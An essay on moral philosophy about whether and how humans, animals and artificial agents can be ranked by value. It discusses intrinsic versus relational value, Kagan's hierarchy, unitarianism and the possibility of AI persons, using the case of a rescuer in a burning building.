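# Ranking humans, animals and artificial agents when value is not intrinsic

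## What ranking requires, and three ways value can fail to be intrinsic

Ranking beings by their worth is an old practice, and two areas of philosophy bear on it. Value theory deals with what is good, what makes it good and how one good compares with another. The ethics of moral status deals with which beings matter for their own sake, and how much. Clarke and Savulescu (2021), in *Rethinking our Assumptions about Moral Status*, compare such rankings with the British peerage, in which an earl stands above a viscount and a viscount above a baron. Ordinary judgments supply only part of such a ranking. Most people place humans above other animals, but no ranking of the other animals is widely accepted, and people disagree even more about embryos, brain organoids (small clusters of human brain tissue grown in a laboratory) and artificial intelligence.

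People who rank beings usually assume that the ranking rests on what each being is like in itself. They place a human above a dog, for example, because of what humans can think, feel and do. Some philosophers instead hold that a being's worth comes from someone's attitudes, from the being's relations to others, or from the alternatives we compare it with. Whether we can still rank beings on these theories depends on what "in itself" means and on what a ranking is.

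A single case makes the theories easier to compare. A fire breaks out in an apartment building, and a rescuer has time to save only one of three: a human stranger, the rescuer's dog, or a household robot. A child loves the robot, and nobody knows whether it is sentient (able to feel anything). The three differ in both their own characteristics and their relationships to other people, so two philosophers can agree about whom to save but disagree about why.

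### Intrinsic value and final value

A thing has an intrinsic property because of what it and its parts are like, whatever else exists, and a relational property because of how it relates to something outside it. The dog's capacity for pain is intrinsic, and its sharing a home with the rescuer is relational. Relations between a thing and its own parts count as intrinsic. Rabinowicz and Rønnow-Rasmussen (1999), in *A Distinction in Value*, give the example of a car, which has four seats whatever else exists.

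We can also distinguish instrumental value, which a thing has as a means to something else, from final value, which it has for its own sake. The robot has instrumental value if it cleans the floors, but it is harder to say whether it has any value beyond that. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intrinsic vs. Extrinsic Value* (2002) sets out the traditional argument that something must have final value. If we ask why it is good to help a person in need, the answer may be that it is good for people's needs to be met. If we ask why that is good, the answer may be that it brings them pleasure. These explanations must eventually stop at something whose goodness does not depend on the goodness of anything else.

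Philosophers long treated the two contrasts as one. *Two distinctions in goodness* (Korsgaard, 2012; first published in 1983) separated them. Final value is the opposite of instrumental value, and intrinsic value is the opposite of extrinsic value, which a thing gets from something outside itself. Once the contrasts are separated, the argument about where explanations stop shows, at most, that some things have final value, as Rabinowicz and Rønnow-Rasmussen point out. It leaves open whether they have that value because of their intrinsic properties or because of a relation, as a rare stamp might.

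### Moore's definition and the isolation test

The English philosopher G. E. Moore gave the strict account of intrinsic value from which most later work starts. In *The Conception of Intrinsic Value*, Moore (1922) called a kind of value intrinsic when a thing's intrinsic nature alone determines whether the thing has it, and to what degree. He meant that the same thing cannot have the value in some circumstances and lack it, or have less of it, in others. He also meant that anything exactly like that thing must have the value to exactly the same degree.

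Rabinowicz and Rønnow-Rasmussen broadly keep the definition but relax its first part, because a person's intrinsic properties can change. If smoke injured the stranger's brain, she might lose the ability to reason. If her value rested on that ability, her value would then fall, even though it had been intrinsic all along. They therefore distinguish intrinsic value from essential value, which a thing has in every possible situation where it exists.

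Moore used "must" in the second part to mean that exact duplicates would have the same value even in a universe with quite different laws of nature, just as any patch of colour exactly like a yellow patch would be yellow there too. Value that depends on someone's feelings does not meet this standard. If a thing's beauty consisted in its pleasing a certain person, an exact copy could exist in a universe without that person, and the copy would not be beautiful. Moore concluded that intrinsic value cannot be subjective, though he admitted that he did not know exactly what kind of necessity he had in mind.

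Value can also be neither subjective nor intrinsic, as Moore illustrates with a ranking of human beings. If "type A of human being is better than type B" means only that evolution tends to increase the numbers of type A and reduce those of type B, the ranking doesn't depend on anyone's feelings. But in another environment, or under other natural laws, type B might flourish instead, and it would then be better although neither type had changed. Moore thought that defenders of "objective" value would object to this ranking as strongly as to one based on feeling, so he concluded that they really wanted intrinsic value.

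Moore had earlier proposed a test for such value in *Principia Ethica* (1903). As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on intrinsic value recounts, he advised readers to consider which things they would judge good if those things existed entirely alone. A reader who found that only pleasure passed this isolation test would be a hedonist. Moore thought that result absurd, because it would make a world containing only pleasure better than a world with slightly less pleasure but also knowledge, love and the enjoyment of beauty. To rank things by the test, one compares the value each would have alone. In the fire, one would leave out the dog's life with the rescuer and the child's love for the robot, and consider only a person, an animal that feels and a machine that may or may not feel.

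Some people use "intrinsic" less strictly. Hurka (2014), in *Value Theory*, describes a view on which a state's intrinsic goodness is the share of the world's goodness located in that state, whatever properties that goodness depends on. The strict usage is more helpful for ranking, because the looser one hides the difference between a dog that counts because it can suffer and a dog that counts because it is someone's companion.

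### Good-making properties and constitutive grounds

Even under the strict definition, "depends on" is ambiguous. A thing's value can depend on its good-making properties, which are the features that make it valuable, or on its constitutive ground, which is what makes those features count as good-making at all. Philosophers say that value "supervenes" on the good-making properties. Rabinowicz and Rønnow-Rasmussen explain the difference with chess. Whether a move is permissible supervenes on the move and the position on the board. But these settle the matter only because people have conventions that define the game, and those conventions are not part of the move or the position.

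Some philosophers think that preferences are the constitutive ground of value, as conventions are of chess. Suppose that the stranger matters because people care about her for her capacity to think and feel. Their caring is then the constitutive ground of her value, while her capacities are the good-making properties. Since those capacities are intrinsic to her, her value supervenes wholly on her intrinsic properties, even though other people's attitudes confer it. Rabinowicz and Rønnow-Rasmussen argue that Korsgaard missed this possibility when she reasoned that a thing's value must be extrinsic if human desires confer it.

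The two roles differ in practice. A person who acts for the dog's own sake can cite its pain as a reason, but not her own desire that the pain stop, which stays in the background of her motivation. The roles also differ in reach. People can now value a forest that will stand after the last human has died, and if attitudes ground value, the forest keeps its value after the valuers are gone. Rabinowicz and Rønnow-Rasmussen concede that chess is a poor guide here, since a move that is legal under present conventions would be illegal under different ones. This longer reach weakens Moore's argument against subjective value, which assumed that a copy of a valuable thing would lack the value in a universe without valuers. Someone who lets actual attitudes extend to merely possible things need not accept that assumption.

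O'Neill (1992), in *The Varieties of Intrinsic Value*, reached a similar conclusion by distinguishing the source of value from its object. Under emotivism, the theory that moral statements express feelings instead of stating facts, someone can still cheer for the survival of rain forests after human extinction. Humans are the source of that value, but the forests are its object, and emotivism leaves open what people should cheer for. The opposite theory, that value does not come from human attitudes, also leaves open what has value. W. D. Ross accepted it but held that a universe without minds would contain nothing good in itself. O'Neill therefore warns against inferring, as environmental writing often does, from "all value comes from humans" that "everything else is valuable only as a resource for humans".

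Michael Zimmerman raised an objection to Rabinowicz and Rønnow-Rasmussen. If people in the actual world prefer that the forest survive, then the forest has, in every possible world, the property of being preferred in the actual world. Zimmerman suggests that we could count this property among the forest's good-making properties and drop the separate category of constitutive grounds. Rabinowicz and Rønnow-Rasmussen answer that people who act for a thing's own sake do not appeal to the fact that anyone prefers it. This is persuasive as a description of how people reason, but it does not rule out Zimmerman's alternative as an account of what value ultimately depends on.

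### Three departures from intrinsic value

A philosopher can depart from Moore in three ways. The first is to hold that attitudes confer value, so that the stranger would have no worth unless someone's attitudes, actual or ideal, gave it to her. The second is to hold that relations ground value, so that the dog's place in a household is part of what makes it valuable. The third is to hold that value is comparison-dependent, meaning that how much a thing is worth varies with the alternatives it is compared with. Larry Temkin calls this the Essentially Comparative View. For instance, the capacity to feel may be what counts when we compare the dog with the robot, and the capacity to plan a life when we compare the dog with the stranger.

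These departures are independent. Attitudes can confer value on the stranger for her intrinsic capacities alone, and in the same amount whatever else is in the building. Relations can ground value without attitudes, as in Moore's evolutionary ranking, where which type survives depends on the environment, not on anyone's opinion. And the comparison can change a thing's worth even when all the properties at issue are intrinsic, as the capacities to feel and to plan are. Comparison-dependent value differs from rarity because it varies with the options in a choice, including options that never become real, whereas rarity depends on what else exists. Someone can also combine the departures, for instance by holding that collectors' attitudes give a stamp its value and that collectors have those attitudes because the stamp is rare.

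The moral philosopher Jonathan Dancy defends a position close to the third. As Rabinowicz and Rønnow-Rasmussen report it, a thing's value may result from its intrinsic features, while circumstances elsewhere determine whether those features can produce value. They set this complication aside, but it matters for ranking because a being could rise or fall with its surroundings even if all the properties that make it good were intrinsic.

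### Orders and scales

To rank things is to arrange them by a relation such as "better than". A full ranking is transitive and complete. Transitive means that if the stranger is above the dog and the dog is above the robot, the stranger is above the robot. Complete means that for any two items, one is above the other or they are level. A partial order is transitive but leaves some pairs unranked. In a family tree, the relation "is an ancestor of" places a grandmother above a mother and a mother above her daughter, but does not rank two cousins against each other. Ordinary opinion about animals, as Clarke and Savulescu describe it, has gaps of this kind.

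An unranked pair is different from a tie. Some philosophers add a further relation, parity, between items that are comparable even though neither is better and they are not equal. Being unranked is also different from having an unknown rank. Nobody knows whether the robot can feel, so its rank may be unknown, but it could still have a definite place in the order.

Losing transitivity is a more serious problem than losing completeness. If the ranking omits a pair, the rescuer lacks guidance only about that pair. But if the stranger ranks above the dog, the dog above the robot and the robot above the stranger, then whichever one the rescuer saves, one that ranks higher is left in the fire.

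An order gives positions without distances. The numbers 3, 2 and 1 represent the order stranger, dog, robot, and so do 100, 2 and 1. A scale with distances carries more information, and choices under risk require it. Let *h*, *d* and *r* be the values of saving the stranger, the dog and the robot, with *h* > *d* > *r*. The rescuer can save the dog for certain, or try to reach the stranger with probability *p* of success and have time only for the robot if the attempt fails. If expected value is the right guide to risk, the attempt is better when

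*ph* + (1 − *p*)*r* > *d*, that is, when *p* > (*d* − *r*)/(*h* − *r*).

With values of 10, 5 and 0, the rescuer should make the attempt if its chance of success exceeds one half. With values of 10, 1 and 0, any chance above one tenth is enough. The order is the same in both cases, and from the order alone we can infer only that the threshold lies somewhere between 0 and 1. Comparing the combined worth of five dogs with that of one person would also require a zero point and the assumption that worth adds up.

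### What exactly one ranks

A being's rank can mean its value, the weight of its interests or the strength of its protections. Its value is how good or precious it is, while its interests concern what is good *for* it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on intrinsic value mentions a villain whose health is good for him, although one might deny that his being healthy is a good thing. Weighing interests means deciding how much a given benefit or harm counts when it falls to one being rather than another. The utilitarian philosopher Peter Singer argues for equal consideration of human and animal interests, so that a dog's pain counts as much as an equal pain in a person.

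Most writers use "moral status" to mean the strength of a being's protections. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Grounds of Moral Status* ascribes moral status to a being if and only if it counts morally for its own sake, even if only a little. There are then reasons, for the being's own sake, to treat it in some ways and not in others. Full moral status is the highest degree, and most people ascribe it equally to all adult humans. It brings a very strong presumption against killing the being, experimenting on it or making it suffer, and this presumption holds even when killing the being would save several others with the same status. Some philosophers add strong reasons to aid the being and to treat it fairly. A lower degree of status may involve weaker reasons or fewer kinds of reason. For example, there may be a presumption against causing a chicken pain but none against killing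 it. Clarke and Savulescu question whether "full" is the right word, since beings with a still higher status seem possible.

Philosophers also disagree about how finely to rank beings. On a threshold conception, every being that has the relevant capacity has the same status, however well it exercises that capacity, so the ranking has only a few broad levels. On a scalar conception, status rises with the capacity. This avoids sudden jumps in status, but if the capacity were intelligence, cleverer people would have a stronger right not to be killed, which few people believe.

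A stronger reason to save one being than another does not show that it has higher moral status. Both Singer and Jeff McMahan, a moral philosopher, hold that death is very bad for an ordinary adult human and not very bad for most animals. On that view, a rescuer has much more reason to save a person than a rabbit even if the two have equal status, because the person has more to lose. Special ties also add reasons that are not part of status, since the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on moral status defines status only by reasons that every moral agent has. A parent has an extra reason not to kill her own child, but this does not give her child a higher status than other children. By the same standard, the rescuer's life with the dog gives the rescuer a reason to save it without raising its status. The child's grief is a reason to save the robot for the child's sake, and a rescuer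 could act on that reason while believing that the robot has no moral status.

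## The view that only a being's own properties can rank it

Moral individualism is the view that a being's own characteristics, not the groups it belongs to, determine how we may treat it. The American philosopher James Rachels, who named the view, did not make clear whether "characteristics" could include relations such as being someone's child. In *Our Fellow Creatures*, McMahan (2005) accepts that such relations give reasons to the people in them, but holds that only intrinsic properties confer moral status, because only they give reasons to everyone.

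### Why individualists set relations aside

Rachels argued from consistency. If we think it wrong to treat a human in some way because she has certain characteristics, we must also object to treating an animal with the same characteristics that way. Likewise, if an animal's lack of some capacity makes it permissible to use the animal in an experiment, then, other things being equal, it is permissible to use a human who lacks the same capacity. Rachels accepted this, and thought it a mistake to respect the life of an infant with Tay-Sachs disease, a fatal inherited disorder of the nervous system, more than the life of an intelligent and sensitive chimpanzee. McMahan observes that almost everyone rejects moral individualism at this point.

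Most people accept the argument when it raises an animal's status. McMahan imagines an animal made self-conscious and autonomous by a genetic anomaly. He expects most people to rank it above other animals, perhaps level with a human person. Its species has not changed, so its capacities must determine its status.

The way people ordinarily treat animals gives individualists a second motive. *Against Moral Intrinsicalism* (Delon 2015) describes how people name and cherish pet mice, handle laboratory mice in anonymous batches and destroy the mice they regard as pests. These mice may be alike in themselves and differ mainly in their use to humans. Delon quotes the philosopher Lori Gruen, who warns against counting popularity, usefulness to others, political expediency and social prejudice. She argues that people have long used such relational properties to exclude outsiders, and that the resulting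 practices were unacceptable.

Delon takes the warning seriously but denies that it supports moral individualism. Even if popularity is a bad basis for moral status, some other relation might be a good one, so individualists have to examine relations one at a time. McMahan does this with membership of the human species, which he compares with parenthood and shared race. Parenthood is close and personal, and nearly everyone thinks it matters morally. Shared race is a purely biological tie, and most people now regard it as a pernicious basis for loyalty. McMahan thinks shared species is more like shared race, since it too consists only in genealogy, genes or the ability to interbreed. He adds that loyalty to our species probably does more harm than good, because it benefits a fairly small number of vulnerable humans and encourages people to disregard a vast number of animals.

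### From capacities to an order

Shelly Kagan's *How to Count Animals, more or less* (2019) gives the most developed ranking based on individual properties. Kagan summarises the argument in *For Hierarchy in Animal Ethics*. The features that make a being matter morally come in degrees, and a being with more of them should count for more unless something special prevents it. Animals have some of these features, so they count, but people have them to a greater degree and so count for more. Animals also differ from one another in these features, so some animals count for more than others.

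In his review *How to Count Animals, more or less, by Shelly Kagan*, the philosopher Jeff Sebo lists four features on which Kagan bases status: the capacity for well-being, agency (the ability to set and pursue goals), the potential to gain a certain status later, and the fact that one could have had that status if things had gone differently.

A theory of this kind easily produces a transitive ranking. If each being's status is a number that depends only on that being, the numbers stay the same whichever beings we compare, and "greater than" is transitive for numbers. Completeness is harder. Suppose that dogs have richer emotions than octopuses, while octopuses are better at solving problems. Until we decide how to weigh emotion against problem-solving, we can't rank the two by their capacities alone.

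A higher status can bring weightier protections or more of them. Timmer (2023), in *On the Idea of Degrees of Moral Status*, points out that the two don't always go together, because one being may have a few interests that weigh heavily and another may have many that weigh little. One formula for weight that Kagan discusses multiplies a being's well-being by its status, so if a person has a status of 1 and a dog has a status of 0.5, a loss of 10 units to the dog matters as much as a loss of 5 to the person.

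Kagan's argument from distribution is meant to show that we need such weights. Many philosophers hold that a benefit matters more when it goes to someone who is badly off. We can represent this by valuing each life at the square root of its well-being, so that each extra unit adds less than the one before. Suppose a person has 81 units and a mouse has 4. Raising the person to 100 adds 1 to the total value, since the square root goes from 9 to 10. Raising the mouse to 9 also adds 1, from 2 to 3. Five units for the mouse then matter as much as nineteen for the person, and a sixth would give the mouse priority. If we instead multiply the mouse's gain in value by a status of 0.1, the person comes first by a wide margin.

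Kagan finds it implausible that we should favour mice over people in this way. Someone who rejects weights could accept the result, give up the special concern for the badly off, or look for a principle of distribution that avoids it. Kagan argues that any such principle will either give the wrong results when we apply it to people or make an interest's weight depend on whose interest it is, which brings back hierarchy. The argument has no force against a utilitarian who only adds up well-being, because that view gives the badly off no extra weight.

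### Limited hierarchy

Like any scalar conception of status, Kagan's threatens human equality, because ordinary adults differ in their psychological capacities. Kagan is not very troubled by this, since these differences are tiny compared with the difference between a person and a fly. For readers who are troubled, he offers a solution he calls practical realism, on which we should judge moral rules by how well they would work for agents with our actual limits of knowledge and motivation. People cannot reliably apply a ranking with a hundred levels, so the best rules probably have about six.

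The result is a limited hierarchy in which all ordinary adult humans share one level. Below them Kagan tentatively puts the most intelligent animals, such as great apes, dolphins, whales and squid. Dogs, pigs and parrots come next, followed by rabbits, cows and squirrels, then by fish, reptiles and most birds, and finally by insects and spiders. We would normally place an animal by its species, because we cannot investigate each individual's mind, with exceptions in clear cases. If a golden retriever took a miraculous vitamin and began to write poetry and discuss its plans for next summer, it should have the same status as a human person.

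Kagan presents these levels as conjectures and does not derive hierarchy from any deeper moral theory. He also insists that his ranking does not excuse the way people now treat animals, which he calls a moral horror.

Limited hierarchy matches common opinion well, but it departs from the idea that a being's own properties settle its rank. Humans differ in the relevant capacities but rank equally only because the people who apply the rules cannot track small differences. Agents who could measure minds much more finely might need more levels, and the theory does not guarantee that all humans would share the same level.

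### The unitarian reply

Unitarianism is Kagan's name for the rival view that every being with moral standing has the same status. Singer's principle of equal consideration is the best-known example. Unitarians are usually moral individualists too, since they use a being's own properties to decide whether it counts, but they put every being that counts on the same level. They can still save a human before an animal with less to lose, as Singer would, so they differ from Kagan most clearly when the stakes are equal. If a person and a dog are in equally bad pain and there is only one dose of painkiller, a unitarian has no reason based on status to prefer the person, while Kagan does.

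Kagan thinks unitarianism is especially implausible when combined with rights. Most people who believe in rights think it wrong to kill one person to save another. If a fish has the same right to life, it is also wrong to kill a fish to save a person. Allowing rights to give way when enough is at stake does not avoid this result. Saving one life is not enough to justify killing a person, so on a unitarian view it cannot be enough to justify killing a fish.

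Sebo, a unitarian, is prepared to accept such consequences. He replies that our reactions to cases like this are poor evidence, because people underestimate what animals can feel and do, favour their own species, and know that they would have to change their lives if animals mattered more. Rounding our estimates up would not fix this, because the same biases would influence how far we rounded. Sebo also suspects that people confuse status with other reasons for helping humans, such as knowing better how to help them and having reciprocal relationships with them.

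This weakens the support for hierarchy but doesn't establish unitarianism, because a biased judgment can still be true. The two views may also differ less in practice than in theory. Kagan and Sebo, for instance, both condemn the current treatment of animals. Allegri (2021), in *Unitarianism or Hierarchical Approach for Moral Status?*, doubts that the choice between the views makes much practical difference and sees equal consideration of interests as a possible compromise.

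### Humans with severe cognitive impairments

Most people want to rank all humans equally and above all animals. McMahan, in *Challenges to Human Equality*, identifies two obstacles. The "separation problem" is to find a morally significant intrinsic difference between all humans and all animals. The "equality problem" is to explain how all humans can be equals when some have psychological capacities no higher than those of certain animals. The philosopher Eva Kittay doubts that we can ever be certain that a human's capacities are only those of an animal. McMahan thinks such people exist. Some infants are born without the parts of the brain that make consciousness possible, and it would be surprising if no human brain developed to a stage between theirs and an ordinary person's.

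One response is that every human belongs to a kind whose nature is to be rational, even if a particular human is not. McMahan answers with a case in which the same reasoning harms someone. Suppose that humans are born with original sin and deserve damnation for it, but God creates one woman without it. A just God would not condemn her for what is typical of her kind. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on moral status reports another of McMahan's examples, in which scientists enhance some chimpanzees to be highly intelligent. If these "Superchimps" came to outnumber ordinary chimpanzees, high intelligence would become typical of the species, and on this view the ordinary chimpanzees would rise in status without having changed.

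If all humans and no animals had souls, that would be an intrinsic difference that could rank humans above animals. But then we would need to know when souls first appeared in evolution and what happens to a soul when an embryo splits into twins, and McMahan does not think anyone has satisfactory answers.

Kagan responds by appealing to modal personhood, the fact that a severely impaired human could have been a person. He thinks this raises her above animals with similar minds, though it probably leaves her below other humans. McMahan, in *On 'Modal Personism'*, objects that the idea covers only those who once had the potential to become persons and have lost it. If Kagan extended it to beings that still have the potential, it would have implausible implications for abortion and some animals. Modal personhood is also awkward for an individualist because it depends on what might have happened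 in a being's past, so two beings could be exactly alike now and differ in it. By Moore's standard, any value that rests on it is not intrinsic.

Individualists can respond by treating animals better instead of treating impaired humans worse. McMahan, whom Delon quotes, suggests imagining morally sensitive Martians who have no special ties to humans, and treating animals no worse than we think those Martians should treat impaired humans with comparable capacities. This position is consistent, but it gives up the ranking of all humans above all animals. Philosophers who want to keep that ranking often look outside the individual. For example, *Profound Intellectual Disability and the Bestowment View of Moral Status* proposes that relationships can also ground moral status.

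### Where a level begins

Any ranking with levels needs boundaries between them. *Arbitrariness and the threshold for moral status* (2025) examines the objection that every such boundary is arbitrary. Suppose a being needs autonomy of at least degree 5 to reach the highest level. We then have to explain why degree 5 is enough and a slightly lower degree is not, but such a small difference doesn't seem to matter morally.

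The usual answer is that the boundary is vague, like the one between short and tall. The paper replies that a vague zone has edges too, and two nearly identical beings can fall on either side of one. Another answer is that some yes-or-no properties depend on matters of degree without being arbitrary. Water is either frozen or not, although temperature is continuous. But a natural law explains why water freezes at the temperature it does, and we know of no law that fixes how much reasoning ability makes a being a person. Social conventions can set the pass mark for an exam, but they are a poor basis for moral status because they could just as well uphold prejudice.

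The paper argues that we need a boundary even if any degree of autonomy is enough for status, since we must still say when a collection of simpler abilities first amounts to autonomy. This view also implies either that more autonomy brings more status, which makes humans unequal, or that we are the equals of a being that forms one simple goal every ten years.

The paper proposes keeping thresholds but making them matter less. Crossing one should bring only a moderate rise in status, and large differences should come from being far above or far below it. This rules out a popular combination of beliefs, that all persons are equal and that persons rank far above all animals. A three-year-old child just above the threshold can rank only moderately above a dolphin just below it. If an adult ranks far above the dolphin, the adult must also rank above the child. The paper concludes that we should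 keep human equality and give up the belief in a large superiority over animals.

The dilemma depends on some individuals being close to the line on each side. If a wide gap separated the least capable human from the most capable animal, we could place the threshold anywhere in the gap without changing anyone's status. Young children and people with severe impairments make such a gap unlikely.

### Beings above humans and persons without feelings

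If capacities determine rank, a being with much greater capacities than ours might rank above us. Kagan finds this humbling but acceptable. Schwitzgebel, in *Superhuman Moral Standing*, describes three ways it could happen. A being could have far more of something that already matters, such as pleasure or rationality. It could have a morally important capacity that humans lack and cannot imagine, much as sea turtles cannot understand cryptocurrency. Or it could be hard to count, like an artificial mind that splits into a hundred copies and later merges them again. Such a mind might deserve more consideration than one person, but there may be no definite answer to how much more.

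Human equality makes it harder to argue that a being ranks above humans because it has more of some capacity. If humans are equals because they all pass some threshold, a superhuman being that passes it would also be our equal, unless its capacities were so much greater that they amounted to a difference in kind. But anyone who relies on a threshold must answer the objection that thresholds are arbitrary.

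Artificial minds also raise the question of whether a being must be able to feel to rank highly. Howells-Whitaker and Lazar (2026) argue in *Artificial Persons* that it need not. They start from the political philosopher John Rawls's view that someone is a full and equal member of society if she has two "moral powers". One is the ability to understand principles of justice and act on them, and the other is the ability to form and pursue her own idea of a good life. They argue that neither power requires sentience. If so, an AI system could share our moral status without feeling anything, and we could recognise this without first resolving the dispute about machine consciousness.

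They do not think current AI systems have these powers or that future systems will acquire them by accident, but they think developers may soon be able to build them in deliberately. The powers would also have to last. A program that runs for a few minutes might conceivably feel something, but it is much less clear that it could be a person, since Rawls thought of people as exercising these powers over a complete life.

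Many readers will doubt that a being without feelings could be our equal. Howells-Whitaker and Lazar consider whether to add a sentience requirement to Rawls's account, abandon the account, or give artificial persons exactly the same rights as humans. They tentatively prefer instead to accept artificial persons and reconsider what such different kinds of persons would owe one another. Their case is strongest for people who share Rawls's aim of keeping disputed theories of the mind out of politics. Someone who thinks nothing can matter to a being that feels nothing can treat their conclusion as a reason to reject Rawls's account, a response Lazar once briefly defended.

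### The verdict on the fire

A moral individualist ranks the stranger, the dog and the robot without considering that the dog belongs to the rescuer or that a child loves the robot. A unitarian puts the stranger before the dog because she has more to lose. Kagan gives the same reason and adds that her losses count for more. This ranking could change if the stranger had a severe cognitive impairment, but a rescuer in a burning building cannot check for this, and Kagan's rule is to go by species in ordinary circumstances.

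The robot's rank depends on facts the rescuer does not know. If it can neither feel nor set goals of its own, it has no moral standing on Kagan's account, and the dog comes first. If it pursues goals but feels nothing, Sebo reports that Kagan would still give it some standing, while a philosopher who thinks sentience necessary would give it none. If it has lasting versions of Rawls's two powers, Howells-Whitaker and Lazar would regard it as a person, like the stranger. The rescuer would then want to know whether the robot has a backup, since with one it might lose much less in the fire than the stranger would.

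Animals can be judged by kind because members of a species usually have similar capacities. This does not work for artificial agents, because a term like "household robot" describes a job, and two machines that do the same job may have very different minds.

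## The view that relations can make a thing valuable for its own sake

Many philosophers now think a thing can have extrinsic final value, meaning that its relational properties make it valuable for its own sake. Bradford observes in *Uniqueness, Intrinsic Value, and Reasons* that Moore's opposing view is no longer orthodox. A moral individualist leaves the rescuer's life with the dog out of the ranking, which may seem right if a thing made valuable by a relation is valuable only for the sake of whatever it is related to. Philosophers who accept extrinsic final value reject that inference. Most examples in this debate are objects such as stamps, pens and dresses, which avoids disputes about minds.

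### Rare stamps, untouched forests and a famous dress

Korsgaard gave two arguments for extrinsic final value. In the first, she argued that a thing's value is extrinsic because human desires confer it. This does not follow, as Rabinowicz and Rønnow-Rasmussen object, because people can confer value on a thing for its intrinsic properties alone.

A better argument needs a good-making property that is itself a relation, and Korsgaard's other argument uses usefulness, which is a relation to people's needs. People want mink coats, handsome china and enamelled frying pans partly for their own sakes, but only because such things are useful. Kagan (1998), in *Rethinking intrinsic value*, agrees that a thing's value for its own sake may depend partly on its instrumental value. Tucker (2017), in *The Concept of Intrinsic Goodness*, reports his best-known example, the pen Abraham Lincoln used to sign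 the Emancipation Proclamation. Although the pen has long since served its purpose, Kagan suggests that the world is richer because it still exists.

Kagan and O'Neill also point to rarity, which depends on what else exists. O'Neill adds the example of a wilderness that is valuable because humans have never touched it. Rabinowicz and Rønnow-Rasmussen add an original artwork, a dress that belonged to Princess Diana, Napoleon's hat and a gun that a soldier used at Verdun. In the historical cases, the object gets its final value from the importance of a person or event connected to it.

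Rabinowicz and Rønnow-Rasmussen ask what kind of value a stamp would have if its rarity made it valuable, without insisting that rarity does. Michael Zimmerman doubts that rarity makes a stamp valuable for its own sake, since other relational properties, such as helping people communicate, make it valuable but not for its own sake, and it is unclear why rarity should be different. Rabinowicz and Rønnow-Rasmussen call this a fair worry, but point out that the same question arises about intrinsic properties, only some of which make a thing valuable for its own sake. Their view therefore allows relations to affect a ranking, but we need a separate theory of what is good to determine which relations matter.

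### Whether the dress is only a means

One objection is that people value the dress only because it connects them with Diana. They would then value the connection for its own sake and the dress as a means to it. Rabinowicz and Rønnow-Rasmussen reply that the wish for a connection may explain how people came to value the dress, even if they don't value it as a means to that connection. Someone who idolises Diana does not merely find the dress useful. The wilderness is a clearer case, because people can value it even if nobody could ever visit it. They therefore can't value it only as a means of contact with untouched nature.

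But a thing that is not a means may still lack final value. Langton (2007), in *Objective and Unconditioned Value*, describes a man who values his wedding ring for the sake of his marriage, and not just for its effects, such as reminding him of his wife. He still doesn't value it for its own sake. An admirer of Diana might value the dress in the same way, for Diana's sake. The wilderness is harder to explain like this, because people don't value it for the sake of a person or event.

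### Whether the value belongs to the thing

Another objection is that the valuable thing may be the state of affairs that Diana's dress exists, rather than the dress itself. The relation to Diana is external to the dress but is a component of this state. The state's value could then depend entirely on its own make-up, in which case Moore would be right.

Rabinowicz and Rønnow-Rasmussen answer that this gets the explanation backwards. If the wilderness's existence is a good state of affairs, that is because the wilderness itself is valuable. They also doubt that anyone can say which state is supposed to be good in the case of the dress. It might be that the dress exists, that it continues to exist now that it does, or that nobody deliberately destroys it. We can think a dress worth preserving without thinking that the world is better for containing it.

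The philosopher Ingmar Persson suggested a different state to Rabinowicz and Rønnow-Rasmussen, namely that the dress once belonged to Diana. This avoids the charge of reversing the explanation, since the goodness of that state does not obviously come from the goodness of the dress. But they find the result strange, because people who treasure the dress don't usually think it good that Diana in particular owned it.

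The reduction is attractive if being valuable means being worth preferring or promoting. To prefer an apple to an orange is to prefer having or eating the apple, and what we promote is always a state of affairs. On this account, only states can be valuable. Rabinowicz and Rønnow-Rasmussen reply that value also calls for other responses, such as cherishing, protecting and admiring, and we direct these at things and people. Kagan, who also supports extrinsic final value, thinks the reduction might well succeed.

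This dispute matters less for ranking things than for adding up their values. Suppose that Diana's dress ranks above an identical dress from the same shop. Someone who accepts the reduction can get the same order by ranking the existence of Diana's dress above the existence of the other. But if we add up values and count both the dress and its existence, we count the same value twice.

### Tucker's defence of Moore

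Tucker, who defends Moore, calls his opponents conditionalists and argues that their examples fail by their own standards. Many conditionalists say that final value is not derivative, meaning that a thing does not get it from the value of something else. But the dress, he says, is valuable because Diana's life and actions matter, and its value would be different if she had been a villain. The pen is valuable because of the good it helped to bring about. Both get their value from the value of something else, so neither has final value. Tucker finds the same flaw when conditionalists define final value as a direct contribution to the world's value, or in terms of what it is fitting to care about for its own sake.

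He concludes that the pen, the dress and the coat have sentimental value, meaning that they can stir people's feelings. Such value is always for some particular person, so it doesn't provide an impartial ranking of things. He thinks conditionalists wrongly infer that a thing is valuable from the fact that people value it. He allows that his argument may not apply to O'Neill's untouched forest.

Tucker's case depends on treating "valuable because of something else" as incompatible with "valuable for its own sake". Tenen (2022), in *How Final and Non-Final Valuing Differ*, gives conditionalists a way to question this. On his account, we value a thing for the sake of something else when we want it to contribute to that other thing and treat this desire as a reason to look after it. A woman may value her grandmother's ring because she loved her grandmother, yet not want the ring to contribute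 to anything. Her valuing is derivative, but she does not value the ring for the sake of something else. Tenen leaves open whether people value heirlooms for their own sakes, and his account concerns valuing rather than value. Still, a conditionalist could answer Tucker by accepting that final value can be derivative.

Tucker, in *From an Axiological Standpoint*, develops the appeal to states of affairs. Suppose a friendship between Linus and Sally is good only if it makes them happy. We could say that the friendship has extrinsic value when it makes them happy, or that a wider state, their happy friendship, has intrinsic value. Tucker prefers the second description because the wider state includes everything that makes it good. He also asks what purpose a ranking of pens or coats would serve. Value theorists have traditionally ranked lives, outcomes and possible worlds, which he regards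 as combinations of states of affairs.

A curator who can save only one object from a burning museum could use a ranking of objects, although Tucker could say that she is really ranking outcomes. Persons are a harder case for him, because philosophers influenced by Immanuel Kant hold that persons themselves have ultimate value. Tucker replies that this value has no degrees, since we do not owe some persons more respect than others. If he is right, it cannot rank one person above another, but it could still give a two-level ranking, with every person above everything that lacks it.

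### Relations as conditions

Dancy's distinction between the features that make a thing good and the conditions under which those features count offers another way to interpret the examples. Korsgaard's mink coat fits this well, because we can say that its workmanship makes it valuable, but only if the coat is useful. Diana's dress fits less well, because her admirers value it for having been hers and might not care about its cut or fabric.

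On Dancy's account, the coat's value can count as intrinsic, but the coat could still lose that value without changing if coats became useless. His account therefore does not restore the kind of ranking that Moore's definition allows.

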